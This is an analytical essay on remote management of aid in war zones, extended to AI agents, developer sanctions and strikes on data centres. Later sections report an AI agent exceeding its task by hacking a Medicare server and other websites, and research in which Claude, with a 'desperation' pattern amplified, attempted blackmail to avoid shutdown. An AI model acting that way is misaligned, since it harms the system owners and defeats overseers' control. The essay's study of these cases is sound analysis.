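*Once Removed* (Stoddard, Harmer and Renouf, 2010) defines remote management only as an agency's response to insecurity. That response sometimes includes withdrawing employees who come from other parts of the country, as well as foreign staff. The definition excludes agencies that work through local organisations as a matter of policy, including in peacetime.

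Managers' distance from their projects varies. Some visit several times a week but never stay overnight. Others work from the capital or a neighbouring country, rarely or never visit, and leave most decisions to people on site, who may work for the agency, a local charity, a village council or a trucking company. Aid to opposition areas of Syria came from Jordan, Iraq and Turkey, under a legal framework that, according to Allegra Lab, successive UN resolutions had created.

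Managers who cannot visit projects look for other ways to check on them. *To Stay and Deliver* (Egeland, Harmer and Stoddard, 2011) describes how the UN refugee agency monitored housing projects in Iraq. Its local partners took photographs before, during and after construction and uploaded them with coordinates to a database that held 10,000 projects, and the agency tied its payments to the pictures. In Afghanistan, WFP hired three private firms to check distributions in areas that the UN had closed to its own staff. Another organisation there plotted its projects on satellite images, and one agency had a vendor, a local official and a community member all sign for each activity.

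Most of what researchers know about the results comes from interviews. For *Once Removed*, Renouf spent two weeks in Kabul and interviewed 33 practitioners. The team interviewed another 25 people elsewhere and compared Afghanistan with Iraq, Somalia, Sri Lanka and Sudan. Egeland and his co-authors conducted six field studies, interviewed 255 people and surveyed more than 1,100 national aid workers. Five years later, Jackson and Zyck followed up with *Presence & Proximity*, for which they consulted over 350 people and collected more than 1,700 survey responses, half of them from national staff.

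Six in ten of those respondents reported that their organisation had adopted remote methods. Across Afghanistan, Somalia, South Sudan, Syria and Yemen, the average was 77 per cent. Among people with direct experience of remote management, about a quarter considered it very effective, about half said it was somewhat effective but considerably reduced quality and accountability, and 8 per cent said it was not effective at all. These are aid workers' opinions, in some cases about their own projects. Donini and Maxwell describe remote management as typically a last resort before suspending operations, but Jackson and Zyck found that it had become the default for many organisations.

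### What managers no longer see

Remote managers depend on what others tell them, which gives them what Stoddard and colleagues call a "narrow keyhole view" at best. Most of the foreign staff who ran programmes in Syria from across the border admitted to Jackson and Zyck that they understood little about the places they were helping, how their partners obtained access, or what the aid achieved. Subcontracting was part of the reason. A donor would fund a UN agency, which funded an international charity, which funded a Syrian one, which might hire a contractor. Each layer made it harder to know how the people at the bottom were behaving.

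Monitoring had improved, but mainly at recording what an agency had delivered. A photograph can prove that a house has a roof, but not that the builder got there without paying anyone for passage. Some commercial contractors in Afghanistan did pay protection money to warlords or Taliban commanders. One donor representative told Stoddard's team that contractors were sometimes more expedient because they were willing to negotiate with whoever held power. For a neutral agency, such payments are worse than shoddy work because the agency may be financing one side of a war without knowing it.

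In Somalia, where WFP had used private hauliers since 1997, a UN monitoring group reported in 2010 that as much as half the food aid was being diverted through a network of partners, contractors, WFP staff and armed groups. WFP replied that there was no proof that its staff or partners had diverted aid, and welcomed an outside investigation. Even if the figure is right, it does not show how much food would have gone missing with foreign managers on the spot, because armed groups also steal from agencies that are present.

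Distance also distorted judgements of danger. Jackson and Zyck found that headquarters staff tended to see more danger than staff on the ground did, partly because of media reports and single dramatic incidents. After violence broke out in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, in September 2015, UN agencies resumed work within days, while some international charities stayed away for four months or longer. Most of the security advisers and evacuees whom the researchers interviewed thought the long absence unnecessary. In Afghanistan, by contrast, managers suspected that local staff played down risks because they might lose their jobs if an honest account led to the project's closure.

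Some agencies dealt with this by finding more people to ask. A coordinating body for charities in Iraq trained 24 local organisations around the country to collect information on needs, politics and security, and shared it with agencies still working from Jordan. Local people could collect useful information in place of foreign staff, but somebody had to be there to do it, and managers needed some way to check what they heard.

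### Relations with commanders and communities

Acceptance tends to weaken when the people who obtained it leave. Agencies told Stoddard's team that they struggled to keep talking to armed men who had previously guaranteed their safety. One agency considered it virtually impossible to start a remote project from scratch, which suggests that many remote programmes relied on relationships built in person.

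Egeland and colleagues found that the organisations that communicated and negotiated most actively with all parties generally had the best access and security. In Afghanistan, the ICRC reached more than 10,000 people through 500 meetings in one year, while many other agencies held few or no such meetings. This is a correlation, and causation may run both ways, since a commander who already tolerates an agency is more likely to agree to meet it.

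Agencies can also lose contact with local people while remaining in the country, if their staff withdraw behind compound walls. Aid organisations call this "bunkerisation", and it can make staff more vulnerable. In Baghdad around 2009, UN staff could not leave their compound to see their programmes, and the Iraqis who carried out the work often could not get through the security perimeter to report on it. In Afghanistan, soldiers from the international coalition escorted a group of foreign visitors on a monitoring visit to a project, which may have put the local workers in danger after the visitors left.

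Local staff sometimes did better than the foreigners they replaced. One charity in Somalia left most negotiations over access to its national staff, trained them intensively in humanitarian principles, and believed that its access had improved. But local staff may belong to one side of the conflict through family, religion or politics, which makes impartiality harder to practise and prove. Stoddard and colleagues found that agencies acknowledged this problem but had given it little thought when designing remote programmes. Good relations with a community also did not stop armed men from outside it.

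The studies found that advocacy became weaker under remote management, although one would expect managers who had moved to safety to speak more freely if fear had kept them quiet. Protection work, meaning efforts to guard civilians against abuse, also became weaker. Stoddard and colleagues attribute this to the loss of first-hand information, without which an agency's accusations carry less weight. The agency also still had local employees who could suffer for what it said. None of the three studies set out to measure whether agencies took sides more often once their managers were safe, so they cannot confirm or refute the idea that exposure to danger enforces neutrality.

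### Who faces the danger instead

Remote management moves much of the danger from foreigners to local people. An earlier study, on which *Once Removed* builds, found that attacks on national staff were rising relative to attacks on foreigners, and that this coincided with greater use of remote management. Jackson and Zyck later reported that foreigners' share of incidents had fallen further. But nationals made up more than 95 per cent of international agencies' staff on average, so they would account for nearly all victims even if everyone faced the same risk. The rate of attacks per worker is better evidence than the share of incidents, and only the earlier study used it.

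Being local did not protect people as reliably as the agencies had often assumed. An employee from another province can be as much of an outsider as a European, and neighbours may resent a villager for his relatively high salary. Attackers who want to drive an agency out can attack whoever is left. When local organisations in Somalia asked the agencies that funded them for money to protect their workers, some were told, "Security is your contribution."

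In Sri Lanka in 2008, the government warned aid agencies that it could not guarantee their safety in the north, where it was about to attack Tamil rebels. The agencies evacuated their foreign staff and employees who came from other regions. Local staff stayed in the combat zone, and some agencies asked them to keep handing out aid under siege. The departing staff of one agency took a risk themselves by leaving radio equipment with their colleagues, against government instructions, along with all the cash they had.

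Moving danger from foreign staff to local staff can also weaken its restraint on the people in charge. In the invented example of the valley clinics, danger to staff made up 10,000 of the director's possible loss of 30,000 patients a year. Suppose he brings his foreign doctors home and, without quite admitting it, counts the danger to the local nurses as only 3,000. His possible loss falls to 23,000. With a one-in-four chance that the armed group finds out, the expected loss from spying is 5,750 patients, slightly less than the 6,000 he would gain. The group can still shoot his nurses, but that threat is no longer enough to deter him from spying. If he cared about the nurses as much as he had about the doctors, bringing the doctors home would not have changed his decision.

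### Aid that would otherwise have stopped

Remote management kept aid going. By mid-2009 almost all international staff had left south-central Somalia, and local staff and partners carried out most of the relief work that continued. Victor de la Torre Sans, who directed Oxfam programmes from Nairobi, recalled in Devex's *Trust, patience, relationship-building skills* that the remote system he helped build for Somalia proved useful when the armed group Al Shabaab expelled international organisations. Another agency, forced out of Niger, eventually handed its programme to its national staff and helped them found their own organisation. A representative of a major agency told Stoddard's team that some local charities, once trained, had met their targets considerably better than the international ones.

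Remote management should be judged against what would have happened without it. Most agencies compare it with stopping aid altogether. Jackson and Zyck's interviewees mostly considered this a false choice, because some organisations had kept their own staff in the same countries by working harder to gain local acceptance. Stoddard and colleagues also reject the argument that aid in any form is better than none. Their position is stronger if half the food aid in Somalia really was failing to reach the people it was meant for.

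The comparison between remote and direct projects is also confounded, because agencies withdraw from the most dangerous places first. Of 380 major security incidents between 2006 and 2008, 82 led directly to an agency suspending, withdrawing or relocating its operations. Programmes in such places might have gone badly under any management. The choice of country also affects the comparison. A 2016 study cited in Devex's *Humanitarian actors are failing the world's most vulnerable, new report finds* found about four times as many organisations responding to emergencies with little or no conflict as to the most dangerous ones. The remote project in a comparison is therefore often in a war zone, while the direct one is somewhere much less violent.

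Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, is a slightly fairer comparison. Most UN agencies and international charities evacuated when the Taliban attacked the town in September 2015. Most of the charities returned fairly quickly and could respond to the crisis, while the UN struggled for weeks to get back in. But the attack had destroyed the UN's offices, so even here the two groups did not start from the same position.

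The three main studies are not independent, because Stoddard and Harmer co-wrote the first two and advised on the third, whose research ended in March 2016. In their review *No Longer a Last Resort*, Rivas and Martins described the wider literature as growing but limited. The loss of information and the transfer of risk are the best-supported findings, because people in several countries described how each happened. The claim that distance itself leads armed groups to withdraw their consent is plausible but less well supported, since agencies often left because those groups were already hostile.

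### Digital aid and the humanitarian principles

Remote managers need data to replace what they can no longer see, and that data brings its own risks. Devidal, an ICRC policy adviser writing in his own name, argues in *Lost in digital translation* (2024) that agencies have taken up new technology for the wrong reasons. He says humanitarian organisations compete for scarce funds and treat innovation as an advantage over their rivals. He also says they have adopted the technology industry's fear of being left behind, and consider humanity, impartiality, neutrality and independence only afterwards.

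Devidal describes several ways this can hurt the people the agencies serve. Someone can use data collected for relief to watch, find or persecute them. Agencies may overlook communities without a connection, and biased algorithms may exclude others. Money spent on a new system is not available for immediate relief, and aid may become less transparent and less human. He argues that technology is not inherently neutral, and wants agencies to use the humanitarian principles to decide whether to adopt a tool at all.

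He does not oppose technology. Telemedicine brings specialist advice to places that few specialists can reach, digital payments make aid cheaper to deliver and give recipients more choice, and data analysis can help agencies decide what to do. He identifies risks but does not measure how often they materialise, so his argument does not show that digital aid is less neutral overall than other aid.

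Remote managers use photographs with coordinates as proof that a partner did the work, but a commander may see them as reconnaissance. Egeland and colleagues report that satellite phones and positioning devices have made local armed groups suspicious. An agency that moves its managers away and then asks for more pictures, lists and locations may give commanders more reason to suspect it of spying, while leaving fewer people there to explain what the information is for. If the other side obtained the data, the agency would in effect have spied for them, even without intending to.

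### From a remote manager to an AI agent

An aid agency could give an AI agent much of a remote manager's work, such as reading field reports, answering questions from drivers and checking photographs of deliveries. The agent would have the same limited view of the field as the manager, but could probably examine it more thoroughly by reading every report, comparing thousands of pictures and writing to local staff in their own languages. Many of the managers in Stoddard's interviews said language was a particular obstacle to managing remotely. The agent could also ask thousands of recipients directly whether their food had arrived, without going through four layers of subcontractors.

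But the agent could not learn what nobody was able or willing to report. Its survey would miss people without phones, as Devidal's argument implies, and anyone whose network the authority had shut down. During the fighting in Sri Lanka, the government tried to block communications with the area where local staff were still working. A recipient with a fighter standing beside him might report he had received everything. If local employees thought the agent's assessment could close their project, they would have the same reason to play down danger as they would with a human manager.

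Remote management transfers risk to the people who carry out the work, and so does an AI agent that directs people. If the agent plans a convoy's route, someone still has to drive the truck, and an agency could come to treat the driver's safety as one more quantity in a plan. If the agent replaces someone who would have answered questions at a dangerous distribution point, it eliminates that person's risk. Remote management by humans rarely achieves this, and it is a real advantage as long as using the agent does not put its users in danger.

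A human remote manager can also have a personal stake in the safety of local staff. He may have worked in the area and may know the driver. If his carelessness gets the driver killed, he may have to telephone the family, and he could lose his job. An AI agent may have no colleagues in danger and no career to lose, but the employees of the organization that deploys it may have both. Some of the old restraint therefore survives as long as those employees supervise the agent closely and face consequences for its mistakes. The evidence on remote management is reasonably informative about this arrangement, but much less so about a company that offers an AI agent directly to civilians in a war and has nobody in the country.

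The electronic voucher cards that WFP gave to refugees in Lebanon are perhaps the closest precedent. When Islamic State fighters briefly captured the town of Arsal, people there could still use the cards to buy food, according to Jackson and Zyck. The cards worked without WFP having to send in staff who could be taken hostage. But WFP had distributed them before the fighters arrived, and people could only spend them where a shopkeeper was still willing to open.

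## What an authority can do to an AI agent it cannot arrest or kill

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its AI model Claude to behave, generally favours good judgement over strict rules. It compares Claude to experienced senior professionals, whom people trust to work without a checklist. Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues object to this comparison in *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, published by the Integrity Institute, an organisation of people who work on the safety of online platforms. They argue that people give professionals discretion because they are accountable as well as skilled. A doctor, for example, can lose her licence, her job or a lawsuit. They write that Claude has no licence to revoke, that it cannot be held liable, and that there is "no body that bears the cost of a bad call".

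A commander could object that an AI agent asking him to let a convoy through loses nothing if it deceives him. He would be right about the agent, but the company that trained it and the organisation that deployed it both have money, employees and customers to lose. Wimmer and colleagues warn that when people describe an outcome as something Claude "decided", they overlook the company that built and deployed it.

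A sanction can therefore restrain an agent indirectly, if the loss reaches people who can change how the agent behaves. An authority can impose several sanctions, which differ greatly in who bears the loss.

### Blocks, fines and exclusion from a market

The easiest sanction is to cut the agent off from its users. In January 2026 Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, after users used it to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. Indonesia blocked it on 10 January and Malaysia a day later. xAI and the social network X, where many people use Grok, restricted image editing. By early February all three countries had restored access, though Indonesia attached conditions.

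A block, like a delayed visa, is easy to impose and to lift. It is hard to say how much these blocks achieved, because British and European regulators, who oversee larger markets, were pressing X over the same images in the same weeks. People could also get around the blocks with software that routes their traffic through another country. The blocks immediately hurt ordinary users, most of whom had presumably made no such images.

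An armed group that holds a valley can cut off access to the agent by cruder means, such as switching off a phone mast or confiscating phones at a checkpoint. Displaced people in the valley who use the agent to find out where food is available would then lose that information. The developer may have no measurable financial loss.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the duties that the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act places on developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion. An order to withdraw a model is fairly close to the revocable licence that Wimmer and colleagues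 found missing, although the company holds the licence.

The Commission can use these powers only to enforce the Act, which covers matters such as documentation, copyright and the management of severe risks, and does not require neutrality in a war. The powers also work because developers want to sell in Europe. A small authority that imposed a similar fine on a company without local assets would need a foreign court to collect it. Threatening to exclude a company from a market has little effect if the company does not operate there. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, do not offer their services in Iran, for example.

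### Threats against the company's employees

An authority can still arrest people who work for the developer or deployer, if any of them live within its reach. In September 2021, as Russians began voting in a parliamentary election, Google and Apple removed an app made by allies of the imprisoned opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The app recommended the candidate in each district with the best chance of beating the ruling party. The Washington Post reported the following March that Russian agents had gone to the home of Google's top executive in Moscow and given her 24 hours to have the app removed or go to prison. Google moved her to a hotel under an assumed name, but the same agents came to her room. Both companies removed the app within hours.

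The app had no body to threaten either, but the authority could threaten to detain the Google executive, as it could an aid agency's local staff. The threat worked because managers in California cared what happened to her. But Google was made to obey one side just before an election, and a company that gives in to such a threat becomes less neutral. An authority that pressed an AI developer in this way might demand that the developer's agent stop telling people about a massacre, or that it report who had asked.

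An authority can also lose the ability to pressure a company by threatening its local employees. In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Google moved most of its employees out of Russia, and its Russian subsidiary filed for bankruptcy after the authorities seized its bank account. Russia could still block Google's services, but it had far fewer Google employees to arrest. Many AI developers have never had staff in the places where aid agencies negotiate for access.

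In wartime, an authority may threaten violence rather than prison. On 31 March 2026, Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of its armed forces, warned that it would treat 18 American companies operating in the Gulf as "legitimate targets", according to Faye Simanjuntak of the Asia Society. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) lists Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta among them and reports that the IRGC told employees to evacuate their workplaces.

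Employees of technology companies are civilians, and the law forbids attacks on them unless and for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) explains the ICRC's interpretation of direct participation, which has three requirements. The act must be likely to harm a party's military operations or protected people or objects, it must cause that harm directly, and its specific purpose must be to support one side to the detriment of the other. An engineer who keeps an aid agency's agent running meets none of these requirements, but may work in the same office as an engineer who refines a model that picks out military targets. Hickey and colleagues, lawyers who advise companies on such risks, think an aggressive enemy might argue that the second engineer is taking a direct part in hostilities.

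### Summoning the company: the Medicare portal

Australia did not need to threaten anyone when an AI agent broke into one of its government websites in June 2026. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending during an internal evaluation. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then turned to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page without an account or password. It retrieved public and non-public statistics, read parts of internal program files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records.

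If a foreign aid worker had done this in Sanaa, the Houthis would have called it spying, and they would have had some evidence, which their spying accusations usually lack. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted the files. The agent went beyond what its task permitted in order to complete it, and an aid agency could plausibly give an agent a very similar task.

The Australian government did not notice the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) follows the case through almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review covering billions of training and evaluation runs. OpenAI told the government on 10 September, nearly twelve weeks after the breach, by emailing an address where the public can report security flaws. Staff first saw the email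 the following afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the company's head, Sam Altman, had declined to come. Kwon apologised and said OpenAI should have told the government much sooner. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that when asked why OpenAI had not called ministers, he said his colleagues had seen the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical people to contact. He promised that OpenAI would in future notify victims at once, even with incomplete information, and would search its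 agents' activity back to November 2025 for other breaches. He also said the company would support a legal duty to report such incidents.

Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that the committee learned OpenAI's agents had accessed data in at least five Australian federal and state websites, and that the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of similar incidents. Kwon also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach if OpenAI had not sent the email. Australia has a working cyber security service and had its own server to examine, so an armed group with a few laptops would have been even less likely to notice.

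The hearing produced an apology, explanations and promises, but no fine or compensation. The government was still considering whether the breach had broken Australian law, and it now plans legislation on AI safety for 2027. There is some evidence that OpenAI's conduct improved. It told the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours, because it had begun to monitor its agents in real time during training. But this happened the week before the hearing, so the summons cannot have caused the improvement. Public anger after the prime minister disclosed the breach may have contributed. OpenAI's agents had also hacked Hugging Face, an American AI company, in July, and that incident, which prompted the review, may have contributed too.

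Australia's government also has reason to be lenient, because it wants American AI companies to invest in the country, much as a health ministry wants an aid agency's clinics, and a severe punishment might drive that investment away. But a company that hopes to do business in Australia could hardly ignore a summons from its parliament, though it would probably have ignored one from the Houthis.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

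An army can bomb the building that houses the computers an AI agent runs on. On 1 March 2026 (accounts vary by a day or two), a day after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, Iranian drones hit data centres of Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage. In a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *Iran strikes AWS infra*, Amazon confirmed that drones struck two of its sites in the United Arab Emirates directly and that a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it. The attacks caused structural damage and power cuts, and water used to fight the fires did further harm. It is unclear whether the drone in Bahrain was aimed at Amazon.

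AWS divides each region into availability zones, clusters of one or more data centres, so that customers can carry on if one zone fails. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) reports that the March strikes impaired two of the three zones in the UAE and one zone in Bahrain. In April a second zone in Bahrain failed and the whole region went offline.

Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that on 15 September, six months after the first strikes, AWS announced that it could not restore any data that customers had kept only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. AWS was still working on the rest of the UAE region and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

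On 21 July the IRGC claimed that several cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's data infrastructure in Bahrain. TechSpot found no independent evidence of this, and neither Amazon nor Bahraini or American officials confirmed it. Amazon's Bahrain region had already been offline for months, so the outage doesn't show whether the claim is true.

Iran's reasons have also varied. State television said the March attacks were meant "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities. Iran also claimed that American forces had used the sites for intelligence analysis and war simulations. The IRGC described the July strike as a response to American air raids on a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin, according to AzerNEWS's *Iran says it struck Amazon data center infrastructure in Bahrain*. Retaliation is a different kind of reason because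 it would apply even if no soldier had ever used the building.

Iran has attacked data centres, and American and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two in Tehran on 5 March. One was reportedly linked to the IRGC, according to SMEX, a digital rights group in the region.

### When a data centre is a military objective

Armies may attack only military objectives, and everything else is a civilian object. Under Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, a building is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying or capturing it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined the Protocol, but the same definition binds them as customary law.

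Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* applies these tests to AWS. Amazon has a contract to provide cloud services to the American military, but that does not make every Amazon building a target. A data centre is a target only if it serves military operations or is about to, for example by storing intelligence, supporting operational planning or running military AI. A data centre that once trained a model an army later used would not qualify on that basis alone, because destroying it would no longer hinder the army.

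No public evidence shows that any military used the sites in the UAE and Bahrain. American rules generally require contractors to keep government data in the United States or on military premises. But armies like to have computing power close to the fighting because data takes time to travel, so they might have run AI systems at the sites even if they stored nothing there. Under the prevailing view, an attacker in doubt must presume that a building is civilian. It must also decide before it attacks, so it may not bomb a data centre to find out how it was used.

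The authors conclude that the strikes were unlawful if no military was using the sites, and that if one was, there is too little public information for a final judgement. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) goes further and calls the attacks likely war crimes. It also argues that striking a building that hosts both military and civilian data may be indiscriminate, because a bomb cannot hit just one server. The first analysis is more cautious about facts that only the armies and Amazon know, but neither offers much support for Iran.

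An aid agency that runs an AI agent on rented servers should care most about the case where a building actually serves both military and civilian customers. The entire building then becomes a military objective, and lawyers disagree about how much the civilian servers count. In the American and Israeli view, an attacker need not weigh damage to the civilian parts of an indivisible target, while in the ICRC's view it must weigh that damage and refrain if the harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Under both views, the attacker must consider foreseeable deaths and injuries, such as those caused when a hospital loses a system that patients depend on. Inconvenience, such as a banking app that stops working, does not count under either view.

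The ICRC is developing a digital emblem for computer systems, similar to the red cross a hospital can paint on its roof. Servers belonging to hospitals and certain aid organisations would carry a marker that other machines could read and verify. According to Hickey and colleagues, the emblem's developers announced the deployment of a prototype in July 2026. The emblem should help against hackers, who can spare one system and attack another, but it would do little to protect an aid agency's server from a drone strike on an army's server in the same rack. Moffet and Travers want states to physically separate military and civilian data centres. Hickey and colleagues doubt that many companies can do this now, since armies often buy the same commercial services as everyone else.

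### Why a strike does not end the agent

When gunmen kill a relief worker, her agency permanently loses her and whatever trust she had built. A bomb that destroys a server stops the copies of a model running on it, but the developer normally keeps the weights in several places. If the developer has spare computers in another country, it can start new copies there within minutes, and they will behave just as the old ones did.

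The people around the data centre cannot move so easily. In March the strikes disrupted banking, payment and food delivery apps across the Gulf. AWS advised its customers to move to other regions, and most of those in Bahrain did so before the whole region failed, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Those that had not moved lost any data they had stored only there. An aid agency might lose its list of families registered for food, or its record of what each commander had agreed to. Its agent would restart in Frankfurt or Mumbai without those records. A small model on a single machine in the agency's field office would be lost with that machine unless somebody had kept a copy.

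Moffet and Travers add that a strike can cut aid agencies off from the logistics and communications systems they need to respond to the war. They do not document this happening to an agency in the Gulf, but any organisation that keeps all its records in one region would be exposed to it.

A strike is also a poorly targeted punishment for an agent's misconduct. Amazon owned the buildings, but the developer of an agent running in them may be a different company, a tenant that can rent elsewhere. The building may be in a third country, as the ones in the Gulf were, and attacking it can bring that country into the war. Few of the authorities that aid agencies deal with have cruise missiles. A militia angry with an agent is much more likely to retaliate against the person holding the phone.

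### Whether restraint still pays

The condition for restraint, G ≤ q × L, also applies to an AI agent, but its developer or deployer weighs the gain from a breach (G) against the chance of being caught (q) multiplied by the resulting loss (L). If they have nobody in the territory, L is mostly money and reputation.

Suppose a developer earns $2 million a year in a country where an armed group controls a valley. (All the numbers are invented.) A foreign government offers the developer a $10 million contract if its agent will pass on whatever displaced people mention about the group's guns. If the group finds out, the developer will lose its local business. Customers elsewhere may also stop trusting it, and if all of them did, it would lose another $50 million.

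| Situation (invented numbers) | q | L | q × L | Does restraint pay, with G = $10 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the local market reacts | 0.25 | $2 million | $0.5 million | No |
| Customers everywhere react | 0.25 | $52 million | $13 million | Yes |
| A fifth of the worldwide reaction follows | 0.25 | $12 million | $3 million | No |
| Customers everywhere react, but the breach is harder to detect | 0.10 | $52 million | $5.2 million | No |

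The local authority cannot restrain this developer on its own. Its sanction would match the $10 million only if it were certain to catch a breach and its market were five times as large. Whether the developer is restrained depends almost entirely on what people in other countries do.

Anthropic describes Claude as in an "unusually repeated game", because Claude talks with so many people that a lie which looks justified in one conversation can damage trust in all the later ones. This argument is about honesty, but it also applies to neutrality. A relief worker who spies risks her own agency's reputation, and perhaps that of others in the same war, while an AI agent that spies gives every customer of the same model, in hospitals and banks as well as in war zones, a reason to ask what it does with their secrets.

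Economists have studied a similar situation among companies that compete with one another in several markets. Bernheim and Whinston showed in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (1990) that the threat of retaliation in every market can help deter a price war in one, but only if the markets differ. A company that expects retaliation everywhere may as well undercut its rival everywhere. If the markets are identical, its gains and losses then grow in proportion, so the additional markets don't change its decision. When the markets differ, a company may have more than enough to lose in one of them, and the threat of that loss can also keep it from undercutting its rival in another.

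Suppose a developer could gain $1 million by breaking its word in a small country, at an expected loss of $500,000, and $5 million by doing so in a large one, at an expected loss of $20 million. If a breach in one country doesn't affect its market in the other, the developer breaks its word in the small country and keeps it in the large one. If a breach in either country would lose it both markets, breaking its word in both would bring $6 million against an expected loss of $20.5 million, so it keeps its word in both, and the threat of losing the large market protects the small country too.

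A breach damages the developer's reputation in a large country only if people there care about it. Rival companies retaliate because they are the ones being cheated, but people in a distant country may never hear about a breach in someone else's war, and some may even approve of it. If an agent gave away the positions of a group that most governments call terrorist, those governments might offer the developer another contract. The loss of trust is likely to be largest for a breach that could happen to anyone, such as leaking private conversations, and smallest for one that hurts only an unpopular armed group. Such a group has good reason to doubt that the developer's worldwide reputation protects it.

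The low chance of detection also weakens an authority's power over an AI agent. A commander can search a driver's phone or ask his neighbours whom he has been meeting, but he cannot see what happens to a conversation once it reaches a server abroad. He would have learned of the Medicare breach only when an email arrived. Anthropic acknowledges that violations are easier to identify under clear rules than under judgement, which is a reason to prefer rules here. One leaked location proves that an agent broke a promise never to pass on locations, but the commander can prove very little if the agent promised only to weigh the considerations wisely.

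The threat of punishment also deters less if authorities punish the innocent. If Amazon's sites in the Gulf served no military purpose, refusing military work there would not have saved them.

Finally, the condition concerns deliberate choices, and the Medicare breach was not one. Nobody at OpenAI weighed the statistics against the risk of discovery. In such cases the possible loss can work only by making the company more careful. It is worth spending an amount c on prevention if

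c ≤ (p₀ − p₁) × q × L

where p₀ is the chance of a breach without the precaution and p₁ the chance with it. If better monitoring would cut the chance of a breach from 0.30 to 0.10 a year, a developer with the whole $52 million at stake should spend up to $2.6 million on it. One that expects to lose only the small market should spend no more than $100,000. OpenAI said in the autumn of 2026 that it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search its records for misconduct by its agents. It was evidently thinking of more than its sales in Canberra, though it began on this scale only after the breaches had happened.

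### Threats to the agent and threats to the developer

Having no body also has an advantage. A militiaman who wants his cousins on the list for food aid can put a gun to a clerk's head, and the clerk would be foolish to refuse. He cannot do this to an AI agent that keeps the list on a server abroad. Local staff may be safer too, if they really cannot change the list. Schelling observed that giving up the power to comply can protect a person from threats, because threatening him then gains nothing. But this only helps if the militiaman believes the staff cannot change the list, and even then he may beat the clerk or make him telephone someone who can.

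Threats may also affect how the agent behaves. Wimmer and colleagues describe research that Anthropic published in 2026 on patterns inside Claude that correspond to emotions. When the researchers artificially strengthened the pattern for desperation, the model became more likely to attempt blackmail to avoid being shut down. The experiment does not show that an ordinary threat at a checkpoint would do the same, and a model can behave as if it were desperate without feeling anything. But an aid agency should test how its agent responds to threats before assuming they have no effect.

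The developer remains easier to pressure than the agent, as Google's experience in Moscow suggests. Anthropic wants Claude to prioritize not undermining legitimate human oversight over acting on its own ethical views, because training is unreliable and people need to be able to correct a faulty model. It says this does not mean blind obedience, even to Anthropic. But a developer can also retrain a model or change its instructions, so a government that can coerce the developer may be able to alter every copy without threatening any of them. An ICRC delegate who received an improper order from headquarters could refuse it, resign, or warn the commander they were negotiating with. An agent whose instructions were changed under coercion might keep answering in the same courteous tone, and the commander would have no way of knowing about the change.

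## Whether bearing risk earns trust or moral standing

Philippe Gaillard risked his life when he talked to militiamen at the Kigali roadblocks. Many people would say that this gave the militiamen a reason to believe him and gave him a moral standing that someone telephoning from Geneva would have lacked. The first is a claim about evidence, that people who accept danger are more likely to be sincere, and the second is a claim about duty, that anyone who acts among people in danger ought to share it. Both differ from the point that danger gives an authority a way to punish a breach. An AI agent may be unable to show sincerity by accepting danger and still do nothing wrong by being safe.

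### What makes a signal informative

The economist Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how a costly act can reveal what words cannot. An employer does not know which applicants are productive, and all will claim to be. In Spence's simplest example, a productive worker is worth 2 to the employer and an unproductive one is worth 1. Education makes neither more productive, but it is harder for the unproductive worker, for whom each unit has a cost of 1, compared with 0.5 for the productive worker.

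Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y units of education and 1 to everyone else. The unproductive worker does not bother with education if

2 − y < 1

and the productive worker gets it if

2 − y/2 > 1

Both conditions hold when y is between 1 and 2. A diploma then identifies the productive workers, even though it taught them nothing useful. If education were equally burdensome for everyone, no value of y would separate the two groups, because a diploma would be worth getting for both or for neither. However burdensome a signal is, it is therefore informative only if it would burden an insincere sender more than a sincere one, relative to what each stands to gain.

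### Whether going unarmed into a war zone meets the test

Coming unarmed hinders someone planning an ambush but not a midwife, so a commander can reasonably infer that an unarmed visitor is not about to attack him. He can infer much less about whether the visitor is spying, because a spy can count artillery pieces without carrying a weapon.

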